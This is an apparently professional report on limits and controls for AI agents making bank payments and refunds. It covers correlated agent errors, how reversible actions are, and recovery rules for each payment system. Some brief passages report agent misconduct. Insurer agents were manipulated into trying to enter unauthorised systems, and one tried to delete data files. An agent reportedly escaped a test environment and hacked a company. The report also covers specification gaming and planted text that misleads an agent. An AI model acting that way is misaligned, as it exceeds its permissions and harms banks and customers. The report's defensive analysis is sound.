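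People split transactions for ordinary reasons too. In 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order for exceeding its limit of €20 million per order, so staff split it in two. The first part, to buy two million shares, reached the closing auction, but the matching order to sell did not. The purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. In the 2022 error, the trading desk had a limit of $2 billion for each stock but none for the whole basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had one. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that a basket limit would have stopped the entire order.

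The remedy is a running total. Before each payment, the software adds the proposed amount to all payments made in, say, the past 24 hours, including those still in progress, and compares the sum with a second limit. It needs separate totals for the customer, the payee and the agent, because a thief can spread payments over several payees and a faulty agent can spread them over thousands of customers. Singapore's scam rules use such a total. They require a bank to block or hold certain transactions that would remove more than half of an account balance of at least S$50,000 within 24 hours, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide.

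The break-even formula cannot be used to limit an agent's total payments, because it relies on averages and an agent that misreads a rule may repeat the mistake in every payment. The limit is better based on how much money could leave before somebody halts the agent. The Citigroup trader took about 15 minutes to notice the error and cancel the order. In that time, an agent making ten £5,000 payments a minute could send out £750,000. An hourly limit of £50,000 would stop it after the first minute.

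## Whether an agent should have the limits of the staff it replaces

A bank that puts an AI agent to work in its refunds team already has a limit for the job. If clerks can refund up to £1,000 without asking anyone, the simplest choice is to let the agent do the same. The argument for equal limits has three premises:

1. The limit belongs to the task. The bank has decided that a £1,000 refund doesn't need a supervisor, and the refund is the same whether a clerk or an agent proposes it.
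2. The loss is the same whoever causes it. A wrong £600 refund costs £600.
3. Existing controls and audits already fit. The agent's refunds pass through the same ledger, appear in the same reports and go to the same auditors.

Equal limits also have practical advantages. The board has already approved the amounts, and a lower limit for the agent would make customers wait for refunds that a clerk would have paid immediately. Staff limits are also partly meant to prevent theft by clerks, and an agent has no debts or friends to give it a motive to steal.

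### Whether the limit belongs to the task

The bank's own schedule of delegated authority counts against this premise. The same refund can be within a supervisor's limit and above a clerk's, so the limit depends partly on who is acting. Banks give supervisors higher limits because supervisors have more experience and more to lose.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, its reply to the FSB's June 2026 draft, suggests that a bank should ask what an agent may do, in what circumstances, under whose authority and on what evidence, as well as who may enter a system. It also points out that an agent can have its own identity, act on behalf of a person or operate as a privileged part of a system. This makes it unclear which limit the bank should copy. If agents inherit the limit of the supervisor they act for, a supervisor with five of them could commit far more in a day than the board intended.

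### Twenty clerks and one agent

The premise about loss is true of a single refund, but it doesn't follow that a day's refunds carry the same risk.

Suppose twenty clerks each handle 40 refunds a day, averaging £150, and 1% of the refunds are wrong. The bank can expect eight wrong refunds a day out of 800, and a loss of £1,200 if it recovers nothing. If the errors are independent, bad days are not much worse. More than 18 wrong refunds would happen on fewer than one day in 1,000, and 18 would cost about £2,700.

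Suppose one agent takes over the queue. If its errors are also independent and it gets 1% of refunds wrong, all these figures stay the same and an equal limit is reasonable.

But the agent's errors may come from one shared fault. For example, it might misread a clause that applies to a quarter of the refunds. If it does this on one day in 25 and makes no mistakes on other days, the average is still eight wrong refunds a day, but on a bad day 200 are wrong and the bank loses £30,000. A clerk who misread the same clause would get about ten refunds wrong in a day, at a cost of £1,500, and the other nineteen clerks might read it correctly.

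The standard deviation, which measures how much the number of wrong refunds varies from day to day, is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

Here N is the number of refunds, p is the error rate and ρ is the average correlation between errors in any two refunds. ρ is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the refunds all go wrong together or not at all.

| Pattern of errors | ρ | Average wrong per day | Standard deviation | Loss on a bad day |
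|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 8 | 2.8 | £2,700 |
| A quarter of refunds wrong, one day in 25 | 0.24 | 8 | 39 | £30,000 |
| Every refund wrong, one day in 100 | 1 | 8 | 80 | £120,000 |

The formula multiplies ρ by the number of refunds, so a correlation as weak as 0.01 is enough to triple the standard deviation.

The difference is greater if somebody deceives the agent on purpose. A thief who fools one clerk can get at most 40 refunds of £1,000 in a day, or £40,000, and would have to fool all twenty clerks to get £800,000. A thief who fools the agent once could get the whole £800,000, and more if the agent works faster than the clerks did. Giving the agent the same limit as a clerk therefore gives it at least twenty times a clerk's daily authority.

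Clerks can also share an error, because a mistake in the refund manual can mislead the whole team. But some clerks will remember the old rule or ask a colleague about the new one, so the error is less likely to affect every refund.

Running twenty copies of the agent would not make its errors independent, because the copies share a model and instructions. Buying from several suppliers may not help much. AI Standards Lab warned in its response to the FSB draft that different vendors' systems may still fail in the same ways. Rupawalla's Bank-World tests offer some support for this. Agents charged a customer the same fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts. Each of the four models made eight attempts, so every model must have made the error at least three times.

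### Knight Capital and the speed of work

A clerk's pace is a second, unwritten limit. If a clerk takes ten minutes over each refund, a supervisor has time to notice a problem before much money is lost. Khaleej Times, an Emirati newspaper, quoted the June draft's warning that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", and reported that staff may not be able to step in quickly.

Knight Capital, an American share trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent out customers' orders. On that server, new orders set off an old function the firm no longer used. The function kept sending orders to the market because it was no longer counting the shares it had already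 traded.

Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. This left the firm with unintended positions worth billions of dollars. A trader entering one order a minute would have placed 45 orders in that time.

Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but it had not linked the limit to any software that could stop orders. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen and had to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

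The Knight case shows what can happen when software does the trading but the firm relies on people to enforce a limit. Knight's software followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence about the judgement of language models. A clerk's limited speed is the easiest of the clerk's restraints to replace. The bank can cap the agent's actions per minute in the software around it, and base the cap on how long staff need to notice a fault and halt the agent.

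### Whether existing controls fit

Some existing controls work better for agents than for clerks. Ordinary software can use the agent's log to check every refund against the ledger overnight. Once the bank knows which clause the agent misread, it can search for every affected customer and correct the agent for all future refunds. With clerks, it would have to find and retrain each one who misunderstood the clause.

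Other controls depend on errors being independent. Suppose auditors check a sample of refunds each month. If errors are independent, the bank loses about £24,000 over the 20 working days before the auditors report. If a fault affected a quarter of refunds throughout the month, the auditors would almost certainly find it, but the bank would already have lost £600,000.

Maker-checker also gives less protection when two copies of one agent fill both roles. The payment software would accept the copies if they had separate logins, but the second would probably repeat the first one's mistake. The checker should be a person, or ordinary software that tests the payment against the bank's records.

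Fortunately, a shared fault is easy to find if the bank looks early enough. If a quarter of the refunds are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains five wrong ones on average. When reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the chance that they miss every one is

(1 − 0.25 × 0.8)²⁰ ≈ 1%

Even if they catch only 30%, the chance is 21% for one sample and about 4% for two.

The software could therefore pay refunds in batches of 100, and start the next batch only after staff have checked 20 from the last one. If they find the fault in the first batch, it costs £3,750 instead of £30,000. That saves £26,250 on one day in 25, or £1,050 a day on average. At £4 a review, the checks cost £640 a day, so on these figures they are worth doing. The checks would do little about independent errors, because staff would not see four fifths of them.

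A running total would not catch this fault, because the agent can pay the wrong customers while the number and size of the refunds stay normal. The bank needs the total to catch surges like Knight's and the samples to catch faults in work that otherwise looks normal.

### What else restrains a clerk

Testing can only partly replace the training that staff receive. A bank can test an agent on thousands of cases before launch, far more than it would give a new clerk. But the results apply only to the version it tested, so a bank that lets a supplier change the model without notice can't be sure they still hold. The Financial Stability Board draft notes that even small changes in the wording of an instruction can significantly change a language model's output. It suggests keeping a record of each version so that the bank can return to an earlier one. Where a supplier controls the model and restricts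 this, the draft recommends a contract that requires timely information, along with other controls to compensate.

An agent also has no job to lose. A clerk who could be fired has good reason to refuse when a customer asks for access to another department's system. The bank can revoke an agent's access to stop further damage, but the threat of that won't make the agent more careful. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final FSB report in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. In July 2026, CNA reported, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

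Fear of dismissal deters staff from misusing their access, but a bank has to rely on permissions to restrain an agent. An agent can't misuse a system it can't access, whatever its motives. Restricting permissions works well for actions the bank never wants, but less well for refunds, because the tool that issues proper refunds can also issue improper ones.

Software can't be held personally liable, so an accountable manager has to answer for the agent. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping records of who authorised each material action and within what scope, including where one agent passed work to another. These records let the bank hold the right person responsible, but they don't replace the checks a clerk makes on a payment because he would be blamed for a mistake.

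A clerk's sense that something looks wrong is the hardest thing to replace. A clerk who has refunded the same fee thirty times since lunch may wonder why, or may notice that a customer is reading from a script. An agent typically starts each request with no memory of the others. Software can count refunds by type and hold them when the number is unusual, but someone has to anticipate that pattern first. JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms assess whether an agent can recognise when conditions have deteriorated, avoid repeating failed steps and hand over to a person. That is worth testing, but a bank shouldn't raise a limit on the basis of an agent's statement that it will flag problems.

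These safeguards can also weaken if staff lose their skills. DIGIT lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the final report. If the bank keeps two clerks out of twenty to handle escalated refunds, they may eventually forget what ordinary refunds look like, and new recruits may never learn.

### The FSB drops "synthetic employees"

The June draft suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", but this was one item in a long list and did not mention money limits. The draft was also inconsistent on the point, since its section on cyber security recommended special access controls for agents to address the limitations of controls built for human users.

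The final report replaced the suggestion with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to CNA, the FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls that come with agents.

Those reasons apply to all the changes to agents. In its response, JPMorgan Chase objected to the phrase itself and rejected the comparison with employees. The bank accepted that some ways of tracing an agent's actions resemble controls on employees, but wanted firms to concentrate on the capabilities they need for accountability and oversight. It still preferred adapting existing risk frameworks to building new ones, so it accepted part of the third premise, that much of what already exists can be adapted to agents.

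The new wording is relevant to limits because a staff limit assumes that the person using it understands the purpose of the job. If a manager tells a clerk to clear the complaints queue by Friday, the clerk knows that this doesn't mean paying everyone who complains. An agent could find that a refund closes a complaint faster than an investigation does, and pay hundreds of doubtful £900 claims, each within the £1,000 limit.

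Security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have warned about this kind of behaviour, known as specification gaming, in which an agent meets a request through a loophole. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes their view that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. The agencies also point out that an attacker who takes over an agent gets all its privileges, which is a reason to keep those privileges narrow even if the agent performs well.

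### Agents with logins and managers

Some banks nevertheless organise agents much like staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the American bank BNY had dozens of "digital employees" with company logins and human managers. These agents did tasks such as fixing code and validating payment instructions.

A separate login lets the bank tell what each agent did, and a manager gives staff someone to call when an agent goes wrong. The bank can also use its existing procedures to review an agent's access and withdraw it when the agent's job ends. The Financial Stability Board draft describes a related practice at some banks, which "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record its permitted scope in their inventory. The recorded scope is close to a job description, except that software can enforce it.

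None of this requires an agent to have the same limits as the staff it replaces. A bank can give an agent a login, a manager and a written scope, and still cap its refunds at £100. The FSB's change of wording doesn't rule out these arrangements either.

### Three ways to set the limit

The bank can keep the same limit, use a fraction of it or set a new limit for each action.

Keeping the £1,000 limit for refunds is defensible if the bank also caps the agent's speed and checks samples during the day. Without those controls, the bank is relying on the agent's errors being independent, which it can't know until it has run the agent for some time.

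Setting the agent's limit at a fraction of a clerk's is a crude way to allow for shared faults. Dividing the £1,000 limit by the twenty clerks gives £50. At the clerks' combined pace of 800 refunds a day, the agent could then pay out at most £40,000, the same as one clerk could under the £1,000 limit. But with an average refund of £150, a large part of the queue would probably go to staff. The £50 limit would also let through every wrong refund of a £35 fee, and it would be the same for a refund to the customer's own account as for a payment to a stranger. It is most useful at launch, while the bank is still measuring how often the agent is wrong and whether its errors occur together.

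Setting the limit from scratch takes more work, but it is the best option once the bank has that evidence. The bank can use the break-even formula to estimate a limit for a single action, and base the total limit on how long it takes to halt the agent. JPMorgan Chase proposes deciding when an agent must stop or ask a person based on the action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. Under the staff schedule, clerks judge most of these factors themselves.

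An agent's limits could be higher than a clerk's for some actions and lower for others. If software can confirm from the ledger that the bank charged the same fee twice, an agent might safely refund more than a clerk is allowed to, although the board would have to approve the higher limit. For a refund to an account at another bank, the agent's limit might be zero, even if clerks can send £1,000.

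## What makes a bank action reversible

If an agent refunds £2,000 to a customer's own account by mistake, the bank can correct it with one ledger entry, but it may never get back £2,000 paid to a stranger. Reversibility depends on how much the bank can restore, how quickly, and at what cost. A bank that spends a year in court and £3,000 on legal fees to recover £2,000 is left with a larger loss than the original payment.

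Whether an action is reversible also depends on whose position the bank restores. If an agent sends a customer's £2,000 to the wrong person and the bank repays her from its own funds the next morning, she is back where she started, but the bank is £2,000 down.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

Suppose an agent schedules a mistaken payment for 6 p.m. A clerk who notices at 5 p.m. can cancel it. If the agent had instead refunded a fee by mistake, the bank could undo the refund by posting an opposite entry in its own records. Once the scheduled payment has reached another bank, the sending bank has to recover the money from someone else. If the customer lost a house purchase because her money was missing, the bank can only compensate her.

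| Kind of reversal | Who controls it | How long it stays open | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling before execution | The bank | Until its software releases the action | Almost nothing | A log entry, and a delay if someone was owed the money |
| Undoing in the bank's own records | The bank | Often months | Some staff time | Both entries on the statement, and any message already sent |
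| Recovering from someone else | The recipient and the recipient's bank | Until the money moves on, which can take minutes | Staff time and sometimes legal fees | Whatever the recipient has spent or won't return |
| Compensating | The bank, or an ombudsman or court | Often years | The full compensation | The original harm |

A mistake can move down this table as time passes. At 5 p.m. the bank controls the £2,000. Soon after 6 p.m. the payment reaches finality, after which the payment system will not cancel it without the recipient's consent. By the following week the recipient may have withdrawn the money. Even a ledger entry can become hard to undo. If an agent credits a customer with £900 by mistake and she spends it, reversing the entry puts her account into overdraft, and the bank has to ask her for the money.

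### The recoverable share

Reversibility therefore depends on when somebody finds the error as well as on the type of action. The recoverable share, r, combines the two. For each period after the action, the bank multiplies the chance of finding the error in that period by the share of the money it could then get back, and adds up the results:

r = Σ (chance of finding the error in period t × share recoverable in period t)

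The figures below are invented for illustration.

| When the bank finds the error | Share of errors | Share of money recoverable | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 60% | 80% | 0.480 |
| Later, but within a day | 30% | 30% | 0.090 |
| After a day | 10% | 5% | 0.005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.575 |

Errors that nobody ever finds need a row of their own, with nothing recoverable.

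The break-even rule so far assumed that the bank loses the whole amount V when a wrong payment goes through. If it recovers a share r on average, it loses only (1 − r) × V, and the threshold becomes

V* = c / (p × d × (1 − r))

With a £4 review, an error rate of 0.1% and reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the threshold was £5,000. Raising r from 0 to 0.575 increases the threshold to 4 / (0.001 × 0.8 × 0.425), or about £11,800.

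Even with the same payment system and recipients, slower detection can remove most of that increase. If the bank finds 20% of errors within an hour, 30% later that day and 50% after that, r falls to 0.275 and the threshold to about £6,900. A bank that checks its agent's payments every hour can therefore justify a higher limit than one that checks overnight.

The bank can also hold payments for an hour before releasing them. The 60% of errors found in that hour would cost nothing, which raises r to 0.695 and the threshold to about £16,400 if the other figures stay the same. Those figures may change, because many errors come to light only when a customer sees that money has gone. The hold works best if customers can see the pending payment, but it also delays every correct payment.

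The threshold is most sensitive to errors in r when r is high. It is £50,000 at 0.90 and £100,000 at 0.95, so a bank that estimates r at 0.95 when it is really 0.90 doubles the amount an agent can send without review. An average r can also hide large differences in recovery between types of error. If the bank recovers 80% of honest mistakes but 10% of payments to thieves, and half its errors are of each kind, r is 0.45 and the threshold is about £9,100, whereas the threshold for payments to thieves alone would be about £5,600. Thieves usually need the bank to pay an account the customer has never paid before, so payments to new payees should have their own r.

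Recovery work costs money as well. If each error costs k to pursue, the threshold is

V* = (c / (p × d) − k) / (1 − r)

Setting k to £200 lowers the threshold in the main example only from about £11,800 to £11,300. But if 1% of payments are wrong, it lowers the threshold from about £1,180 to £710.

All these versions assume that reviewers are as likely to catch errors the bank would find quickly anyway as errors it would find late. But an obvious mistake, such as an extra zero, is probably easy to spot both before and after the payment, so review probably prevents less loss than the formula predicts.

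### Reversibility in Singapore's guidance

Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations in any industry. The framework lists reversibility among the factors that affect how bad an agent's error is, and autonomy and task complexity among those that affect how likely an error is. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting can easily reschedule it, but an agent that emails an outside party can't take the email back. Changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, may also be hard to reverse.

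The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints and gives permanent deletion of data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. A bank that applied this literally would have staff approve every payment and letter. But elsewhere IMDA describes a level of oversight at which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount", so the framework allows a threshold.

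One of its case studies shows how a firm can overrate reversibility. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into a tier the company calls fully reversible. Its agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. That may be fine for office IT, but in a bank, a wrong password reset could let a thief into a customer's account. Staff can reset the password again in seconds, but that won't recover stolen money. With an audit only every two weeks, the thief could also have had access for days.

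### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its Claude models appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, so the figure represents about 8,000 calls.

Claude classified the sampled calls. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the calls by hand. Claude classified each call in isolation and could not distinguish real financial trades from tests. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of a file, and no more than a few percent came from finance.

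The 0.8% figure also counts calls that need no action tier, such as reading a file or looking something up. If nine in ten calls were reads, about 8% of the rest would be irreversible. The share could be much higher for a bank's payment agent, so 0.8% is not a useful estimate for banks.

### Building undo into an agent's software

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having people check the result afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to judge the code or request beforehand. Their software relies on undoing actions where possible. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the software limits the possible damage, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them. They remarked that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the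 agent to interact with their bank.

A spending ceiling limits damage in a similar way. In another case in the IMDA framework, a payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3 can't make a bank transfer above a ceiling the company declares before each run.

GoEX can get the undo step from the language model or from a list that developers write in advance. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the model's version comes with no guarantee, so they let the model be wrong once and record whether the reversal worked. A bank could not accept even one such failure on an £80,000 transfer. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also warns that a model asked for the compensating step, or the details to enter in it, may make them up. For databases, GoEX has a more reliable option, which is to keep the change provisional until a person confirms it. A bank could do this with a change in its own customer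 system, but it can't keep a payment provisional at another bank.

*Cordon* (2026) treats local changes as recoverable while the agent's task is still open, and delays, audits or compensates for effects that outsiders can see. The software could therefore update an address and prepare the confirmation letter, but send it only after checking the whole task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action restricts later corrections, so the order of steps also matters. If an agent has to verify an invoice, update a supplier's details and pay, the payment should come last.

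For longer tasks, developers often use the saga, a method from databases that pairs each step with a compensating step. If an agent orders a replacement card and then can't update the customer's record, the software cancels the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires this pairing for steps that change external systems but acknowledges that some effects have no compensating step. Reversing an action is even harder when several agents work at once. If one agent wrongly changes a customer's account type and another then charges a fee for it, changing the type back doesn't refund the fee.

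Before reversing an action, the software has to establish what happened. An error message doesn't prove that a payment failed, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares retrying blindly after an uncertain result, which creates a duplicate if the first attempt worked, with waiting for evidence from the receiving service. Reversals require the same evidence, because if the software reverses a £2,000 payment that never left the account, the customer gains £2,000.

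An approved action can also have side effects that nobody approved, such as a notification sent when a database changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares an action's lasting changes with the approved ones before making them final. The software stopped every incorrect change tested across 206 business tasks. It works only inside a boundary it controls, so it would suit a bank's own systems better than payments to other banks.

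Undo is still rare in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Who should score reversibility

The agent should not rate how reversible its own action is. If it mistakes a stranger's account for the customer's savings account, it will wrongly rate the transfer as easy to reverse. A thief could also plant text for the agent to read, claiming that the bank can recall the payment at any time.

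*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models could recognise when they should not act. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the paper's measure of paired accuracy, and 13 scored below 50%. Newer models may do better, and judging whether to act isn't the same as judging whether an action can be undone. Still, it is safer to let an agent's reversibility rating move an action to a stricter tier but never to a looser one.

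As an alternative, *CASEL* (2026) puts a separate layer of software between the agent and its tools to estimate each step's chance of failure, consequences and reversibility. A search and a transfer may both have a 20% chance of error, but the search is easy to repeat. These estimates at least come from outside the agent, though they can also be wrong.

People can instead assign the scores in advance. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person labels each tool with one of five relations: an exact inverse, an inverse that works under a stated condition, compensation with some loss, irreversible use of something, or an external side effect. The last two score zero. A compensating step that loses 10% scores 0.9, or less if that person is unsure of the label. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.8.

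A bank should adapt this scheme rather than copy it. A payment to another bank would presumably count as an external side effect and score zero, even if the bank usually recovers half the money. A harmless refund followed by an email would also score zero if the two were scored together, which is a good reason to score the email separately.

The test results were also mixed, with the gate improving average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and service area. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have legitimately wanted. In one airline test, a version that blocked almost every change did about as well as the full system. Kang and colleagues did not measure how much harm the gate prevented, so their study provides more support for recording the labels where people can inspect them than for blocking actions based on reversibility alone.

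Reversibility scores should come from the people who run each system the agent acts on. Payments staff know when a payment leaves, and lawyers know what the bank can demand back. A language model can draft the scores, but they shouldn't take effect until a person approves them, and any action without a score should count as irreversible. Staff can test an undo step by running the action and its reversal on a copy of the ledger and comparing the result with the original. A copy can't show what the recipient of a payment will do, so for money sent elsewhere the bank has to use its own past cases, recording how long it took to find each error and how much money came back.

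## How much money can be recovered on each payment system

A bank's chance of recovering a wrong payment depends heavily on the payment system that carried it, and also on which side started the payment. In a pull payment, such as a card purchase or a direct debit, a shop or lender collects money from the payer's account. That access is open to abuse, so the rules let the payer's bank take the money back. In a push payment, such as a wire or an instant payment, the payer's bank sends the money and has no access to the receiving account.

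### Finality, recall rules and limits

The table lists payments roughly from easiest to hardest to recover. The time limits are for starting a recovery, and a thief may empty the account long before they run out.

| Payment system | When a payment becomes final | Formal way back | Time limit | Whose consent | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting within one bank | No outside system applies | Correcting entry | Depends on account terms and law | Usually nobody's, if the bank made the error | The bank's own |
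| Card payment | After the dispute period | Chargeback | Commonly 120 days | Not the merchant's, but the merchant can contest it | The card's own |
| Direct debit | After the refund period | Refund from the payer's bank | UK: none. Euro area: eight weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised | Nobody's | No common limit |
| US ACH credit | At settlement, usually within two banking days | Reversal | Five banking days | Nobody's in advance, but the account must hold the money | $1 million if same-day |
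| Cheque | Usually by the end of the next working day | Stop order | Until the cheque clears | Nobody's | No common limit |
| Domestic wire (Fedwire, CHAPS) | At once, on the central bank's books | Request for return | No common limit | The receiving bank's, and usually the recipient's | Fedwire: just under $10 billion. CHAPS: none |
| FedNow and RTP | Within seconds | Request for return | FedNow: 60 calendar days, except for fraud | The receiving bank's | $10 million |
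| UK Faster Payments | When the sending bank submits it | Credit Payment Recovery | None in the system's principles | Usually the recipient's | £1 million |
| SEPA Instant | Within ten seconds | One recall | Ten banking days for a duplicate or technical error, 13 months for fraud | Usually the recipient's | None |
| International transfer | When the last bank credits the recipient | Stop or recall message | No common limit | The receiving bank's, and usually the recipient's | Varies |

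### Ledger entries, cards, direct debits and cheques

Account terms typically let a bank correct an entry it posted by mistake. It has less freedom to reverse a payment between customers, because the recipient may have a right to keep the money. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a thief tricks someone into sending money, sometimes to an account at the victim's own bank. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banks' trade body UK Finance, lists 17,959 fraudulent APP payments between accounts at the same bank in 2025, up from 4,868 a year earlier. In these cases the bank can freeze the thief's account without asking another bank, but this helps only if the money is still there.

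A chargeback reverses a card payment through the card network. The cardholder's bank claims the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can respond with evidence, such as a delivery record. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides. Chargebacks cover only listed problems, including fraud, duplicate charges and goods that never arrived. A bank whose agent has refunded a customer £900 too much can't use a chargeback to recover the money, since there is no merchant to claim from. Raising a chargeback is itself an action to tier, because an agent that files one without grounds takes money from a merchant who did nothing wrong.

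Direct debits protect the payer even better. If an agent collects a loan repayment twice, the Direct Debit Guarantee entitles a British customer to an immediate refund from her own bank, with no time limit. The bank that made the mistake has to return the money rather than try to recover it.

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) carries most US payroll and many bill payments in batches. An ACH credit is unusual among push payments because the sender's bank can try to take the money back without asking first. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, allows this for duplicates and for payments with the wrong recipient, amount or date. But if the recipient's account no longer holds enough money, their bank can send the reversal back.

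Ordinary, slower euro transfers come with a weaker right. The sending bank can issue a recall, but this only requests a refund. The recipient's bank may refuse, and each recall takes a lot of manual work, according to *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025) from CFONB, the French banking standards committee. French banks can join an optional service that reverses transfers when the sending bank's own processing caused the error. This would presumably cover a batch that an agent submitted twice, but probably not an invoice that a thief tricked the agent into paying.

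A bank can stop a cheque until it clears. If an agent posts a customer a cheque for the wrong amount, staff therefore have a few days to stop it. A cashier's cheque, which a US bank draws on itself, is much harder to stop, because a bank that wrongly refuses to honour one may owe damages.

### Wires and international transfers

Fedwire and CHAPS, the American and British systems for large payments, move money between banks' accounts at the central bank. CHAPS has no upper limit and is the usual system for completing a house purchase, according to *What is the Faster Payments Service?*, from the payment company Paytia's glossary.

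In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires. After the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, the sender can cancel it only if that bank agrees and the payment was unauthorised, a duplicate, too large or sent to someone with no right to the money. The recipient's bank can generally rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match, so if an agent gets one digit wrong, the money can reach a stranger even though the agent gave the right name.

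An international transfer often passes through several banks. A stop message can halt it on the way, but once the last bank has credited the recipient, the sender depends on a foreign bank and possibly a foreign court to get the money back. US consumers can cancel many transfers abroad within 30 minutes if the recipient hasn't yet received the money. UK Finance reported that British victims of APP fraud lost £69.6 million through international payments in 2025, 40% more than in 2024.

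### Instant payments

Instant payment systems remove the delay in which a bank might notice a mistake. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), from Pay.UK, which operates the British system, explains that a bank can cancel a future-dated payment until it submits the payment to the central system. After that, nobody can revoke or recall it.

The sending bank can still use Credit Payment Recovery, in which it asks the receiving bank to help recover money that a customer or bank sent to the wrong account. A bank that sends a large number of payments in error can instead use Bank Error Recovery, which gives each receiving bank a file of the mistaken payments. When the same fault in an agent affects thousands of payments, this works much better than individual requests. Neither process revokes the payments, so the bank has to try to recover money that recipients may already have spent.

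FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, has a more precise procedure. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow® Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the sending bank should send a return request within 60 calendar days of settlement, though this limit doesn't apply to reports of fraud. The receiving bank decides whether to return all, some or none of the money, and should answer by midnight Eastern time on the next business day. If it needs to investigate, it should say so by then and give a final answer within ten business days. These response times are strongly recommended, but a thief can withdraw the money or send it on much sooner.

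Occasionally, a FedNow payment can be recovered because the receiving bank delays posting it. The receiving bank can accept the payment, review it before posting it to the customer's account, and then reject it and return the money. The sending bank can't control whether this happens, so banks should not rely on it when designing a matrix.

RTP, a competing American network run by The Clearing House, works on similar terms. U.S. Bank tells business customers that every payment on either network is irrevocable. RTP raised its limit per payment from $1 million to $10 million on 9 February 2025, as ABA Banking Journal's *RTP network to raise individual transaction limit to $10M* (2024) had announced. FedNow made the same increase on 12 November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). RTP's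 original limit was $25,000, according to The Clearing House's *Breaking Barriers* (2025), so a single mistaken payment can now be 400 times larger.

SEPA Instant moves euros between accounts in under ten seconds, and most banks in the euro area have to offer it (Payment Expert's *SEPA Instant payments* (2026)). Its 2025 rulebook removed the €100,000 limit, according to the software supplier ACI Worldwide. A bank can recall a payment because of duplication, technical problems or fraud (Oracle's instructions for bank staff, *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*). If a customer typed the wrong account number, the bank uses a separate request. In both cases, the receiving side decides whether to return the money.

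Since 5 October 2025, banks have been able to send only one recall for each SEPA Instant payment (ECB, 2025). If it is refused, the sending bank can't try again, according to Mambu's *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*. An agent that sends a recall with the wrong reason could waste the bank's only attempt. A bank should give recalls their own row in the matrix and have staff or tested software fill in the reason and evidence.

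### What banks recover in practice

Published recovery rates range from 20% to 88%, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 88% of UK losses, October 2024 to March 2026 | Refunds to victims of APP fraud whose claims met the refund rules |
| 61% of UK losses in 2025 | Money returned to all victims of APP fraud, from refunds or recovery |
| 46% of losses from UK business accounts in 2025 | The same, for businesses and other organisations |
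| 20% of losses to UK CEO scams in 2025 | The same, where a thief posed as a senior manager |
| 66% of the money at risk in selected US cases in 2024 | Money that banks froze at the FBI's request |

The 88% figure, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (2026), is the least useful for estimating recovery. British banks have to refund most victims of these scams, and the regulator measures how much they refund, whether or not they recover anything from the thief. The figure also leaves out payments within one bank and payments abroad.

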